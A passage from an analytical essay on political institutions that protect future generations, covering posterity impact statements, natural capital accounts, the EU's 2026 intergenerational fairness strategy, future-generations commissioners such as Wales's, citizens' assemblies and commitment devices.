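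Singapore's government set up its Centre for Strategic Futures inside the civil service in 2009. According to John and MacAskill, the centre has been influential and has made the country more receptive to warnings about unlikely events with very large effects. The same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so ministers who receive a twenty-year forecast have good reason to expect their own party will have to deal with what it predicts. A similar centre might have less influence where parties often lose power.

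New Zealand's Public Service Act of 2020 required the head of every government department to publish a long-term insights briefing at least once every three years, the length of a parliamentary term. Department heads had to write the briefings independently of ministers and consult the public twice, first on the subject and then on a draft. A minister then had to present the briefing to Parliament. These rules made it hard for a minister to suppress an unwelcome forecast, but they did not require the government to act on it. Department heads also chose their own subjects, so a cautious one could avoid a politically awkward topic.

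John and MacAskill would give research bodies more protection. The bodies would set their own agendas and cover every matter of long-term importance. Professional associations could choose the researchers, to keep politicians from appointing their allies. Legislators might also have to read the reports and respond to them. A government could still reject a report on the minority language, but it would have to explain why in public. These measures would not have saved OTA, because the politicians who receive the advice would still control the budget.

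### Posterity impact statements

John and MacAskill would require a posterity impact statement for any proposed law with significant effects beyond the usual policy window of two to four years. The law's supporters would have to research its long-term effects and publish their findings with the proposal, and opponents could then look for mistakes. Without such a requirement, a research office may publish a good report on woodlands a year after the government has approved a road that affects them.

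If a law's supporters could decide whether it needs an impact statement, they would be tempted to say it doesn't. John and MacAskill suggest three alternatives: requiring a statement for every proposal, letting a minority of legislators demand one, or letting a court order one. Requiring one for every proposal would create work even for minor changes, such as to parking fines, and a minority could demand statements just to delay laws it opposed.

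A bad statement could expose politicians to what John and MacAskill call soft liability, where they risk only embarrassment, or to hard liability, where they face a formal sanction such as having to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage.

Suppose the regional government can treat some toxic waste safely for 3 units or bury it for 1. Buried waste has a one-in-two chance of leaking in thirty years and causing 10 units of damage. A four-year budget leaves out the leak, so burial looks 2 units cheaper. John and MacAskill would allow no pure time preference, but officials could still discount for economic growth. At 2% a year, the premium would be:

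0.5 × 10 ÷ 1.02^30 = 2.76

Burial now costs 3.76 units, which is more than safe treatment. The premium moves a cost from year thirty into this year's budget, so it would influence even a minister who cared only about the next election.

Supporters of burial would then have a reason to argue for a lower estimate of the chance of a leak. If they persuaded the assessor that it was one in three, the premium would fall to 1.84 and burial would be cheaper again. Hard liability therefore works only if someone independent makes the forecast. John and MacAskill would also let a law's expected benefits offset its expected costs, which gives its supporters a similar reason to exaggerate the benefits.

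They want the period of assessment to be open-ended, with no year after which effects stop counting. To make this workable, they would ignore an effect only when there is no reason to think it more likely with the policy than without it. A new road might change who is born and, through them, the politics of the next millennium, but it is as likely to prevent a future tyrant's birth as to cause one. The impact statement can therefore leave out tyrants, but it must include the trees lost to the road.

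The nearest British attempt was the Well-being of Future Generations Bill, which Lord John Bird introduced in the House of Lords but which never became law. It would have required public bodies proposing a change in policy or spending to publish an assessment of its effects on future generations at least 25 years ahead, and to explain how they would reduce any harm. A body could instead have published its reasons for not doing an assessment, although John and MacAskill treat the requirement as universal.

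People outside government can assess policies too. The Calouste Gulbenkian Foundation (2022) and the School of International Futures spent two years developing a method that journalists, think tanks and campaigners can use as well as officials. A government that refuses to assess its own policy can't stop others from assessing it, though it may hold data they need.

### What environmental impact assessments have changed

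Posterity statements are an extension of environmental impact statements. The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to write an impact statement before taking major actions that would significantly affect the environment. The original Act also required agencies to weigh short-term uses of the environment against its long-term productivity, and to list any resources they would irreversibly commit.

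An agency that writes a good impact statement may then ignore it. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". It also held that agencies need not adopt a detailed plan to reduce the damage. In John and MacAskill's description, assessed parties must commit to such a plan and are legally liable if they fail to carry it out, but the American Act does not work this way.

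Researchers have found that environmental impact statements have limited effects. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor studied the US Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. He argued that the statements made a difference because agencies hired environmental specialists to write them, and because outside groups could use them to challenge the agencies in court. In 2007, Stephen Jay and colleagues reviewed four decades of experience with environmental assessments around the world and concluded that the assessments had relatively little influence on whether developments went ahead.

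Counting refusals may understate the effect of impact assessments. A developer who expects an assessment may move a road away from the oldest trees before applying for permission, and the decision will then look like an ordinary approval. Such changes are hard to count because nobody knows what the developer would have proposed otherwise.

The White House Council on Environmental Quality reported in 2020 that final environmental impact statements averaged 661 pages and that agencies took an average of four and a half years to complete the process. Agencies need a full statement for fewer than one in a hundred of their actions, so these figures describe only the largest projects. In 2023 Congress limited most statements to 150 pages and gave agencies two years to complete them.

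Long impact statements are not necessarily accurate. In 1991, Ralf Buckley reported that the numerical predictions he could test in Australian assessments were 44% accurate on average. Most of them concerned effects that people could measure within a few years. A 25-year forecast would probably be less accurate, and its writers would have retired before anyone could check it.

The problem of many small losses, described in the previous section, is also hard to solve with impact statements. In 2025 the US Supreme Court held that the agency reviewing a planned crude oil railway in Utah did not have to study the effects of separate projects, such as the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. It also told lower courts to defer more to agencies' judgement about what a statement should include.

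Posterity statements might therefore improve the design of some policies and occasionally expose a very bad one, but the record of environmental impact statements gives little reason to expect them to stop many popular laws. Taylor's findings also suggest that they would work best where outsiders could sue. Outsiders could sue the public bodies in Lord Bird's bill, but British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament on the grounds that ministers forecast its effects badly.

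### Natural capital accounts

A government can also record the condition of what it leaves behind. Natural capital accounts treat woods, rivers and soils as assets, and could supply the terminal value that short plans omit. Accountants first record the area and condition of each ecosystem, then the services it provides in a year, such as flood protection and recreation. If they want a monetary value, they price those services and add up the discounted value of expected future services.

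Suppose the regional government's wood provides services worth 10 units a year, and the road would remove 30% of it. At a discount rate of 3%, and assuming that the services continue indefinitely, the accounts would look like this:

| | Without the road | With the road |
|---|---|---|
| Area at the end of the plan | 100 hectares | 70 hectares |
| Services each year | 10 units | 7 units |
| Value of the wood as an asset | 333 units | 233 units |

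A four-year budget would include at most 12 units of lost services, while the accounts show a loss of 100. Officials could compare that loss with the road's remaining value at the end of the plan.

Britain's Office for National Statistics has counted only the first 100 years of services from renewable assets. At a constant discount rate of 3%, that cut-off removes only 5% of the wood's value, because discounting reduces the value of later services to almost nothing. The choice of discount rate therefore matters much more than the cut-off.

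Rising prices can hide a physical loss. If woods became scarce and the price of their services doubled, the remaining 70 hectares would be worth 467 units, more than the original 100 hectares. Under the United Nations' accounting standard, accountants record price changes separately for this reason, but a reader who saw only the total might think the region had more woodland than before.

A more basic objection is that some lasting values have no sensible price. If a new plantation stored as much carbon and attracted as many walkers as the ancient wood, the accounts could value the two equally. They would leave out the old wood's four centuries of history and Cohen's reason for keeping a valuable thing rather than replacing it with a better one. The minority language and the villagers' claim to the valley would not appear at all. Statisticians also disagreed about prices, and in 2021 the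 UN Statistical Commission adopted the parts of its ecosystem accounting system that cover physical quantities as an international standard but gave the parts on monetary value a lesser status.

Supporters of pricing reply that budget officials tend to treat anything without a price as worthless. That is often true, but it is a reason to publish some figure, which need not be in money. A government could promise to keep 100 hectares of ancient woodland without pricing them.

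Adding different assets together can also hide a loss in one behind a gain in another. The economist Partha Dasgupta reported in his 2021 review for the British Treasury that between 1992 and 2014, produced capital per person, such as buildings and machines, doubled worldwide, while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40%. Whether people became richer overall depends on how well produced capital can replace natural capital.

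Roman Krznaric's *About the Index* describes a way to limit such trade-offs in an index of how well countries look after future generations. The index uses ordinary averages within each of three dimensions (environmental, economic and social), then combines the three with a geometric mean. A country that scored 10 on the environment and 90 on the other two would have an ordinary average of 63 but a geometric mean of 43. A cleaner river can still make up for a lost wood, because both fall within the environmental dimension, where the index uses an ordinary average.

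Like a research office's reports, the accounts affect decisions only if someone uses them. A statistical office can report that the region's woodland lost a third of its value without the government changing its policies. The accounts also show a loss only after it has happened, unless officials use them to compare plans in advance.

### The European Union's strategy

On 5 March 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted its *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness*, which combines several of these tools. Most of it is voluntary. The Commission promised to compile an index, publish guidance on long-term policymaking for national administrations, support an AI tool for forward-looking policy analysis, and continue its Youth Check, which examines how its main proposals would affect young people. It only "invites" the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national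 governments, to consider how to take more account of different generations. Member states are "encouraged" to continue planning for the long term.

The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations, an advocacy group, notes in *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) that the Commission's promises are political and create no legal obligations, although documents of this type often lead to later laws. It adds that the EU's existing foresight and impact assessments have had limited practical influence. A panel of randomly chosen citizens had asked for an independent two-chamber council for intergenerational fairness, but the Commission left this out of the strategy.

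Several countries already assess laws in a similar way. The Commission lists eight such assessments, including Germany's Youth Check and the Netherlands' Generation Test. Italy has a generational impact assessment, and Tautonico (2026) reports in *AI, clima e demografia* that the sustainability alliance ASviS and Save the Children have published ten recommendations for putting it into practice. The Finnish, French, German and Swedish versions refer to children or young people in their names. A check of this kind can protect today's children and still miss harm that begins after they have died.

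Critics wanted the strategy to change how the EU writes its laws. The Good Lobby's *Europe's first intergenerational fairness strategy falls short on action* (2026) says the strategy has a strong narrative but lacks concrete measures. *Intergenerational Fairness Strategy*, from the Jesuit European Social Centre (JESC), is more positive and calls the strategy a milestone. JESC's *Impact Assessment for Intergenerational Fairness* proposes only minor adjustments to the EU's existing assessments so that they include foresight and check how long-term risks affect fundamental rights.

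The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, adopted its own opinion in the autumn. The committee wants fairness between generations to become a measurable principle in all EU policies, according to its *Measuring and embedding intergenerational fairness in EU policymaking* (2026). The Spanish trade union UGT, which supported the opinion, reports that the committee argued the strategy must do more than raise awareness. The committee proposed using social indicators to tie EU funds to long-term goals, and creating a European council to monitor progress. Mari Carmen Barrera, who presented the opinion, called for every new EU law to come with an assessment of its effects on present and future generations.

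In an earlier proposal on budgets, *Evaluating the impact of public policies in the medium and long term*, the EESC asked member states to identify which generations benefit from their spending, for instance by applying the Youth Check to budget items. The Commission does not have to follow the EESC's advice on either subject.

The Commission launched a pledge on 14 October 2026, mainly for local and regional authorities. Signatories commit to considering the long-term effects of their decisions and how these share benefits and burdens between generations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches new pledge to address intergenerational fairness, future inequality* (2026). The regional government could sign the pledge and still build its road. The Commission's examples include better access to sports facilities and "inclusive mobility", which would mostly help people now alive.

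### What the European index measures

The Joint Research Centre, the EU's in-house research service, published the intergenerational fairness index on 9 November, in *New JRC tool tracks European policies for the well-being of future generations* (2026). The index scores all 27 member states on six indicators, each combining several measures. Giufrè (2026), in *The EU's new intergenerational fairness index*, lists them as social fairness and economic fairness for young people, the same two for older people, environmental fairness, and the resilience of society. Together they cover 27 policy areas. Users can also use the index to compare a generation with people who were the same age in the past.

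Environmental fairness has improved in every member state since 2010. Differences between countries in social fairness have narrowed by 21% for young people and 15% for older people. Economic fairness and resilience have changed little on average, but resilience has declined since the pandemic. Countries that started behind, such as Croatia, Ireland and Latvia, have made progress in at least some areas.

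Four of the six indicators describe how young and old people live today. Only the last two concern what each generation leaves for the next, so a country could improve most of its scores by treating its living citizens better. An improving environmental score also doesn't guarantee that later people will inherit a better environment. For example, a country that halves its yearly emissions is still adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere.

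The index also doesn't show which policies put countries where they stand. National governments control much of education, pensions and social policy, and the Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations concludes that the index cannot be used to judge EU policy as such. Giufrè notes that little comparable data exists on children's wellbeing, young people's mental health or long-term care. He wants the Commission to use the index in the EU's long-term budget and in its yearly review of national economic policies, where a poor score could affect decisions.

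A German research group, the ZOE Institute, is testing a different measure in five countries, including Ireland and Greece. The measure is a matrix that rates whether governments have the means to plan for the long term, such as strategies, skilled staff and funding. It combines five aims with four types of action and marks each of the twenty combinations as missing, emerging or advanced. An index like the Commission's counts towards only one of the four types. The matrix could show that a country with good scores on such an index has no way of maintaining them, though having an office or a strategy on paper doesn't prove that anyone uses it.

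The Commission will publish a progress report on the strategy in early 2028. The report's stated purpose is to inform the EU's contribution to United Nations work on future generations. The strategy sets no penalty for lack of progress. The report will come little more than a year after the first index, and national statistics often take a year or more to appear, so much of the data available by then may predate any effect of the strategy.

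## Offices, committees and assemblies that speak for future people

Future people cannot vote, give evidence to a committee or complain to a minister, so some countries have appointed an official or a committee of legislators to speak for them. This arrangement is called proxy representation. Philosophers have also proposed panels of randomly chosen citizens and a separate chamber of parliament.

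### Four bodies

In 2001 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commission for Future Generations and put a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, in charge. Shoham could demand information from public bodies, comment on bills, and ask legislators to wait while he prepared his comments. He had no veto, but a delay of a few weeks near the end of a parliamentary session can kill a bill. Members of the Knesset complained about the commission's cost and its interference in their work. They did not replace Shoham when his term ended in 2006, and later repealed the law that established the commission.

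Hungary's parliament elected an environmental lawyer, Sándor Fülöp, as its first ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He investigated complaints from the public, mostly about the environment, and could ask a court to stop an activity that threatened serious damage. Reforms that took effect in 2012 made the holder of the post a deputy to the general human rights ombudsman, who now holds most of the formal powers.

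Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are ordinary legislators from several parties, and they study long-term trends. Finnish governments must issue a Report on the Future, and the committee helps the opposition prepare a response, according to Caney. The prime minister chooses the report's subject, so a government can avoid awkward ones.

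Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016.

| Body | Who serves | Strongest power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commission | One commissioner, with staff | Delaying bills | No commissioner after 2006 |
| Hungary's ombudsman | One official elected by parliament | Going to court to stop serious damage | A deputy's post since 2012 |
| Finland's committee | 17 members of parliament | Questioning the government's report on the future | Still running after more than 30 years |
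| Wales's commissioner | One official appointed by ministers | Formal reviews of public bodies | Still running after ten years |

### Whether strong powers shorten a body's life

The table seems to show that bodies with strong powers do not last long. John and MacAskill conclude from the Israeli and Hungarian cases that bodies with a veto or similarly decisive powers are currently too partisan to survive an election cycle. The researchers Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop gave a similar warning to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. They cited the Israeli commissioner's power to delay legislation as one reason the post ended, according to the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026).

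Israel fits the rule well. Hungary fits it less well, because the same reforms turned the separate ombudsman for minorities into a deputy and replaced the one for data protection with a new authority. The governing party, which had won a two-thirds majority in 2010, was reorganising much of the state and would probably have merged a weaker ombudsman for future generations too.

Bodies with hardly any power have also closed. Caney mentions Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, which advised and scrutinised government departments from 2000 until it closed in March 2011. The US Office of Technology Assessment could only advise Congress, which stopped funding it in 1995. These two bodies lasted 11 and 23 years, compared with about five for the Israeli commission and four for the Hungarian ombudsman in its original form. This gives the rule some support, but six bodies in six political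 systems are too few to establish it.

A change of majority may matter as much as the body's powers. Hungary, Britain and the US Congress each downgraded or closed their body soon after a new majority took over. A new majority did not create the body, may associate it with its opponents, and can save money by closing it. Strong powers would give the majority another reason to act against it.

Finland's committee has a protection that the others lacked, because legislators who abolished it would lose their seats on it and a public platform. It also rarely obstructs the government, which may explain both its long life and its modest influence. Caney counts a reform's durability as an advantage only if the reform also works and is just.

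### What the Welsh commissioner can do

The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 places duties on 55 public bodies, including Welsh ministers, councils, health boards and the national museum. Minnis (2026) explains in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* that each body must set objectives that contribute as much as possible to seven national goals, and then act to meet those objectives. One goal is a resilient Wales, and another includes a thriving Welsh language. The bodies must also take account of five "ways of working": thinking long-term, preventing problems, connecting their aims, collaborating, and involving the public.

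These duties mostly govern how a public body decides. If the regional government were in Wales, it would have to consider how closing the nursery classes would affect the language in the long term, but it could still close them.

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales serves for seven years, longer than a parliamentary term, and acts as a "guardian" of future generations' interests, but cannot veto decisions or impose fines. The commissioner's strongest power, under section 20 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, is to review how well a public body is safeguarding future people's ability to meet their needs. The body must take part in the review and respond to its recommendations. It must also take reasonable steps to follow them, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another course. These exceptions are broad enough to let most reluctant ministers avoid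 following the recommendations.

Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, carried out two such reviews, one of public purchasing and one of the Welsh government. She told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get action. Her successor, Derek Walker, took office in March 2023. He announced his first review, on energy policy, in July 2026, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026).

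Reviews are expensive, and the commissioner depends on the Welsh government for money. The economist Calvin Jones told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that the office had £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion, or about £1 for every £19,000. The office used to save up for reviews, but a change in accounting rules stopped it from keeping reserves. Ministers could therefore weaken the commissioner by keeping the budget too small for a review, without amending the Act.

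The office's deputy commissioner, Marie Brousseau Navarro, described three kinds of Welsh commissioner to the committee. The Welsh Language Commissioner is a regulator who can set legal standards and check that public bodies meet them. The Children's Commissioner is a champion for a group of people whose rights are usually written down. The Future Generations Commissioner is a promoter, the weakest kind, so people not yet born have a less powerful commissioner than the Welsh language, which many living voters speak.

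Citizens have not been able to enforce the Act either. The Caerphilly Observer reported the commissioner's understanding that there had been very few attempts to use it in a judicial review, and that courts had refused permission each time. In a judicial review, a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully.

### Decisions the commissioner did and did not change

Supporters of the Act often cite the M4 relief road, a planned 14-mile motorway across the protected wetlands of the Gwent Levels south of Newport. The Welsh government had spent more than £100 million preparing it, and a public inquiry found that the road was in the public interest and that opponents had overstated the environmental objections. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, nevertheless cancelled it in June 2019. Emily Price's *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* reports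 that the cost had risen above £1.6 billion and that Drakeford judged the damage to the Levels irreversible.

Howe had campaigned against the road, and Walker says the Act helped to stop it. The Act probably made it easier for Drakeford to give lasting damage more weight than the inquiry had. But a first minister worried about a £1.6 billion bill could have cancelled the road without the Act, so the commissioner deserves at most part of the credit.

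A less famous case is a more direct example of a changed decision. Stephen Price's *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* reports that Walker forced the Welsh government, which had concentrated on protected rivers, to address all types of pollution in Welsh rivers. The article doesn't include the government's account. It also shares several passages with Business News Wales' *Wales Marks 10 Years of Future Generations Commissioner Role*, so both probably drew on publicity from the commissioner's office.

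Walker has not yet had the same success with data centres. In November 2026 he asked the Welsh government to stop approving new AI data centres until it had national guidance on their use of energy and water. In a poll he had commissioned, 66% of people in Wales were concerned about the centres' effect on natural resources. According to Stephen Price's *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, the government did not agree to a pause but said it was developing a planning policy and would publish an update by the end of the year.

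Shipton reports in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* that on 2 December a minister announced talks with a private investor about an energy park and data centre at Nant Helen, a former opencast coal mine. Ministers had taken over the decision on a large data centre in Cardiff, but they did so on 11 November, before Walker's call, according to Shipton's *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government* (2026). The planning policy could still include some of Walker's conditions.

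### Ten years of the Welsh Act

The Act is meant to change how 55 organisations work, so single decisions are a poor test of it. The Auditor General for Wales has to examine all 55, and Audit Wales' *No time to lose* (2025) found that most had built their well-being objectives into their main strategies, though a few had not reviewed theirs for some time. When auditors visited four new regional committees in 2022, some of the people they met seemed unaware of their duties, and only two of the four committees published objectives on time. The Auditor General concluded that the Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended" and that the health service in particular needed to do more.

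The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee reached a similar conclusion in March 2026, after hearing from nearly 350 citizens and from public bodies. Few of the citizens knew about the Act, though they liked its aims once someone explained them. Witnesses split fairly evenly on whether the Act needed stronger enforcement. Health bodies and some councils feared that penalties would replace cooperation with box-ticking, while Climate Cymru, a campaign network, said that box-ticking was already common.

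The committee recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges and having the Senedd, rather than ministers, appoint and fund the commissioner. The second change would address the risk that ended several of the other bodies, although a parliament can also cut a budget, as the US Congress did.

The Act also created new planning cycles. Local partnerships of councils, health boards and other services must assess well-being in their areas and write a new plan every five years. The Vale of Glamorgan Council told the committee that preparing these documents took up nearly half of each cycle and distracted from long-term problems.

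From the May 2026 election, the Senedd's terms fell from five years to four. The auditor must examine every body once per term, which means nearly 14 bodies a year instead of 11. The commissioner must also publish a major report before each election. Jane Hutt, then the responsible minister, thought the shorter term might give the work more urgency, though she accepted that it could need more money. More frequent reports could help if public bodies learned from them, as Dutch water planners do from theirs, but producing them leaves less time for other work.

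The election also brought in the first Welsh government since 1999 that Labour did not lead. In *A Warning from the Future*, Walker (2026) welcomed the new Plaid Cymru government's commitments that reflected his recommendations, including a national food strategy and targets for nature recovery, though Plaid might have adopted them anyway. Business News Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'* reported that before the vote he had also asked for a Senedd committee modelled on Finland's. His office has so far survived a change of ruling party, unlike several of the other bodies.

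### The United Nations envoy

In September 2024 the members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which is not legally binding. In it they noted the secretary-general's proposal to appoint a special envoy for future generations, but did not create the post. Welsh reports from 2026 disagree about whether the post now exists. Price describes the envoy as proposed, while Business News Wales says the UN has created the position. Neither names an envoy, and an appointment remains unconfirmed.

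### Caney's five-part package

Caney proposes building on the Finnish system. Each new government would publish a Manifesto for the Future, setting out its response to long-term trends. A parliamentary committee would examine the manifesto and, unlike Finland's, scrutinise every policy. It could also question the prime minister. On a regular "Visions for the Future" day, ministers and the opposition would have to defend their long-term plans in public. An independent council, chosen by professional associations, would report on trends and changes over time. Departments would measure their progress towards long-term goals over long periods rather than in reviews every one to three years.

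Under this system, the regional government could not close its nursery classes and mention only the four-year saving. It would have to respond in its manifesto to the council's forecast for the language, and its opponents could compare the manifesto with the forecast in a televised debate. Caney expects public justification to have a "chastening effect" on politicians. That may be true when voters care about the subject, but nothing in the package penalises a government that defends a bad plan confidently. A committee that must examine every policy may also have little time for each.

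Caney judges reforms by whether they work, are morally legitimate, will last and can be adopted. The last two criteria often conflict. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the consent of three-quarters of the states, which makes it hard to pass and hard to undo. A parliament could adopt Caney's manifesto under its ordinary procedures, but the next parliament could drop it just as easily.

### Citizens' assemblies and a second chamber

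John and MacAskill propose a permanent futures assembly of 50 to 250 randomly selected citizens, whose only task would be to advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years, earn roughly as much as national legislators, choose their own subjects and call expert witnesses. They would not have to raise campaign money or seek re-election. The government could reject their advice, but it would risk its reputation by ignoring a group that resembled the whole population.

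No country has a permanent citizens' assembly to speak for future people, but many have held temporary citizens' assemblies. Ireland's 100-member Citizens' Assembly, set up in 2016, led to a referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion and influenced the country's climate plan. This is good evidence that randomly chosen citizens can move a government on a divisive subject, but weaker evidence that they would favour people in 2150 over themselves, since nobody instructed the Irish members to do so.

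Their more radical idea is an upper house of parliament devoted entirely to future generations. Every law would need the approval of both houses. Most members would be randomly chosen citizens, perhaps with some randomly chosen experts. The house would agree on measurable long-term targets with an independent research body and would have to justify its decisions in terms of those targets.

Members' pensions would depend on results several decades later. Someone who joined the house at 35 might receive a larger pension at 70 if the region's woods and rivers were then in good condition. Alternatively, the members at that time could set their predecessors' pensions. A later house would judge them in turn, including for how they had treated earlier members, so each house would have a reason to look beyond its own lifetime.

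The incentive might be too weak to influence an individual member. Suppose good results would add 100 units to her pension in 30 years. At a discount rate of 3%, that is worth 41 units today. If her vote has a one-in-a-hundred chance of deciding the result, voting well is worth 0.41 units to her, and even a small gift from a lobbyist could be worth more. The pension would work better as a signal of the house's purpose than as a financial incentive. Decades of technological change, wars and other governments' decisions would also affect the results, so members would gain or lose money for things they could not control.

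John and MacAskill call the second chamber speculative and say that it would need a stronger long-term culture than any modern country has.

### Extra votes for parents

Parents could also cast votes on behalf of their children, a system known as Demeny voting after the demographer Paul Demeny. Suppose the region has a million adults, of whom 250,000 are parents with 400,000 children between them. In a referendum, 60% of parents and 46% of other adults vote to keep the nursery classes, so the proposal fails with 49.5% of the vote. If the parents also cast their children's votes in the same proportions, it passes with 52.5%.

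Giving parents extra votes on behalf of their children would not change election results if parents voted like everyone else. Those votes would also represent children who are already alive, not people born in 2150.

Proposals to give young adults more influence assume that people with more years ahead of them will support longer-term policies. In *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, John finds little evidence for this. Studies of how people choose between money now and money later were about as likely to find older people more patient as less patient. In a study of 305 Swiss referendums, a 20-year-old was only 10% more likely than an 80-year-old to vote for the environment. In Jacobs and Matthews's experiment on American pensions, age made no discernible difference.

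### Who would make the representatives care?

The physicist Jess Riedel criticised John and MacAskill's proposals in 2020 using public choice, a branch of economics that treats politicians and officials as having their own interests. Riedel asked why members of a futures assembly would benefit future citizens when they had only a mandate, without enforcement or feedback. The same doubt applies to research bodies inside government, which industries and parties would try to capture. Riedel also expected opponents of a project to use posterity impact statements to delay it for reasons unrelated to posterity.

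Tyler John replied that an assembly does not need to make its members care more about the future, because nearly everyone already cares somewhat. Its members are free of the elections, fundraising and party loyalty that stop politicians from acting on that concern, and they have time reserved for long-term subjects. He also said that choosing researchers by lot and replacing them often would make capture harder. He was much less sure how to stop people from using impact statements to obstruct projects.

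His reply implies that an assembly is only as far-sighted as its members. The respondents in the Finnish survey experiment did not face re-election either, yet they were much less willing to support policies with distant benefits. The case for futures assemblies depends on deliberation and expert evidence making people more willing to support such policies. They might, but someone would still have to choose the experts. Riedel's criticism is less damaging to an assembly that only advises, because a captured one would waste money but could not block laws.

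### Two experiments

Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues tested in 2017 whether it helps to give one person the job of speaking for the future. In their laboratory game, groups of three, each representing a generation, made decisions one after another. The first group chose between 3,600 and 2,700 yen, then decided how to share the money. If it took the larger sum, both options shrank by 900 yen for every later group, so the second group had to choose between 2,700 and 1,800 yen.

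In some groups, the researchers asked one of the three members to negotiate on behalf of future generations. These groups chose the sustainable option 60% of the time, compared with 28% for ordinary groups. The negotiator had no veto and had to persuade at least one of the others.

The difference is large, but a 60% success rate is not enough to protect a resource for long. If each choice were independent, five groups with a negotiator would reduce the larger option from 3,600 yen to 1,800 on average, while five ordinary groups would reduce it to 360.

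Oliver Hauser and colleagues studied voting in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). Five people shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next five people. If they took more, every later group got nothing. When people decided individually, about two-thirds took no more than their sustainable share of 10, but the minority who took more almost always destroyed the pool.

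In another version, each person voted for an amount, and everybody received the median, or middle, vote. Suppose the five want 8, 10, 10, 15 and 20 units. Without a vote, they would take 63 in total and destroy the pool. The median is 10, so under the voting rule they take 50 and the pool refills. Groups that voted this way preserved the pool consistently. Voting also reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did. Voting failed to preserve the pool when the result bound only some of the players.

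Both experiments simplified the future. Players knew exactly how much harm they would do, the amounts were small, and no industry paid anyone to argue the other side. Real governments must also choose between different goods for later people, such as building a flood bank and preserving a language. Kamijo's negotiator is still a fair model of a weak proxy like the Welsh commissioner, who can only persuade. The Japanese town of Yahaba has tried the method outside the laboratory by asking some residents to plan as if they were living in 2060. Keishiro Hara and colleagues reported in 2019 that these residents set different priorities from those who represented the present generation.

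Hauser's result applies best to problems in which most voters already want to conserve something that a minority is using up, such as fish in one country's waters. If three of the five players had wanted 15 units each, the median would have been 15 and the vote would have destroyed the pool. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect voting to protect something that the median voter does not value enough. Voters in one country also cannot bind the rest of the world on climate change, a situation that resembles the version of the experiment that failed.

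### Who authorises a proxy for the unborn?

A member of parliament has authority because voters chose her and can remove her, but people not yet born cannot appoint, correct or dismiss a proxy such as Derek Walker. A proxy can therefore attribute his own opinions to people who cannot contradict him. Walker argues that data centres could leave later generations with less water and energy, but a supporter of the centres could reply that those generations will want the jobs and industries they bring. Walker's poll cannot settle this disagreement, because it measured the opinions of people alive now.

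Defenders point out that small children do not choose their guardians either, though a court can replace a bad guardian and the child will eventually be able to complain. John replies instead that future people will live under today's laws and their consequences, so leaving them with no voice is already an inequality of power. On this view, a system that gives them some say by proxy may be more legitimate than one that treats all living citizens equally and ignores everyone else. This is a good reason to have a proxy, but it leaves open who the proxy should be and what later people would want.

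John also defends giving young people more votes than old people, arguing that everyone is young once and so would have equal power over a whole life. That defence does not apply to Demeny voting, because some people never have children.

Giving the proxy a narrower job can limit guesswork. Dennis Thompson's version, as Caney describes it, would make governments justify any harm to future citizens' democratic capacities before an independent authority, perhaps a board of trustees. The trustees would need to know only that people in 2150 will need to be able to choose between woods and roads, not which they will prefer. They could object to a law that made it harder to vote a government out. But they would have little basis for objecting to the loss of the regional government's woodland, because that government's successors would keep their democratic powers.

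The need for authorisation also grows with the proxy's power. When a commissioner only advises, elected ministers still decide, and voters can remove those ministers. An upper house for the future could block laws that most living people wanted, on behalf of future people who had not authorised it. John notes that constitutions already prevent majorities from violating basic rights, and that most people accept this. But those rights are usually written down in advance, while the upper house would decide case by case what future people needed.

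If members' pensions depended on the later results of their decisions, some later people would have a partial substitute for the power to dismiss them. John would apply this retrospective accountability to assemblies of young citizens, because they could expect to live long enough to be judged. Even a 20-year-old member would be unlikely to still be collecting a pension more than about 70 years later, so people born after that could not hold her accountable this way.

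## Laws, courts and funds that bind later governments

Advisers and commissioners can remind a new government of its predecessor's promises, but they cannot make it keep them. If a regional government starts a flood bank that will take twelve years to build, whoever wins the next election could stop the work and spend the money on something else. Voters who expect this may oppose the flood bank from the start.

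### How a commitment device works

A commitment device penalizes a later decision-maker for abandoning an earlier decision, or makes abandoning it impossible. Suppose the next government would gain 2 units of support by continuing the flood bank and 6 by returning the money as a tax rebate. It will choose the rebate. But if it would lose 5 units for stopping the work, the rebate would bring a net gain of only 1, so it will keep building. A penalty of 3 would be too small, because the rebate would still bring a net gain of 3.

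A later government may find it harder to reverse a decision if doing so means paying the builders a penalty, facing a lawsuit, or finding a two-thirds majority. Obstacles can also come from abroad. Düvel and Schmidt note that former Soviet republics made their legal and market reforms harder to reverse by joining the European Union. An ordinary law offers little protection because a majority that dislikes it can repeal it, as Israel's parliament did with its commission for future generations.

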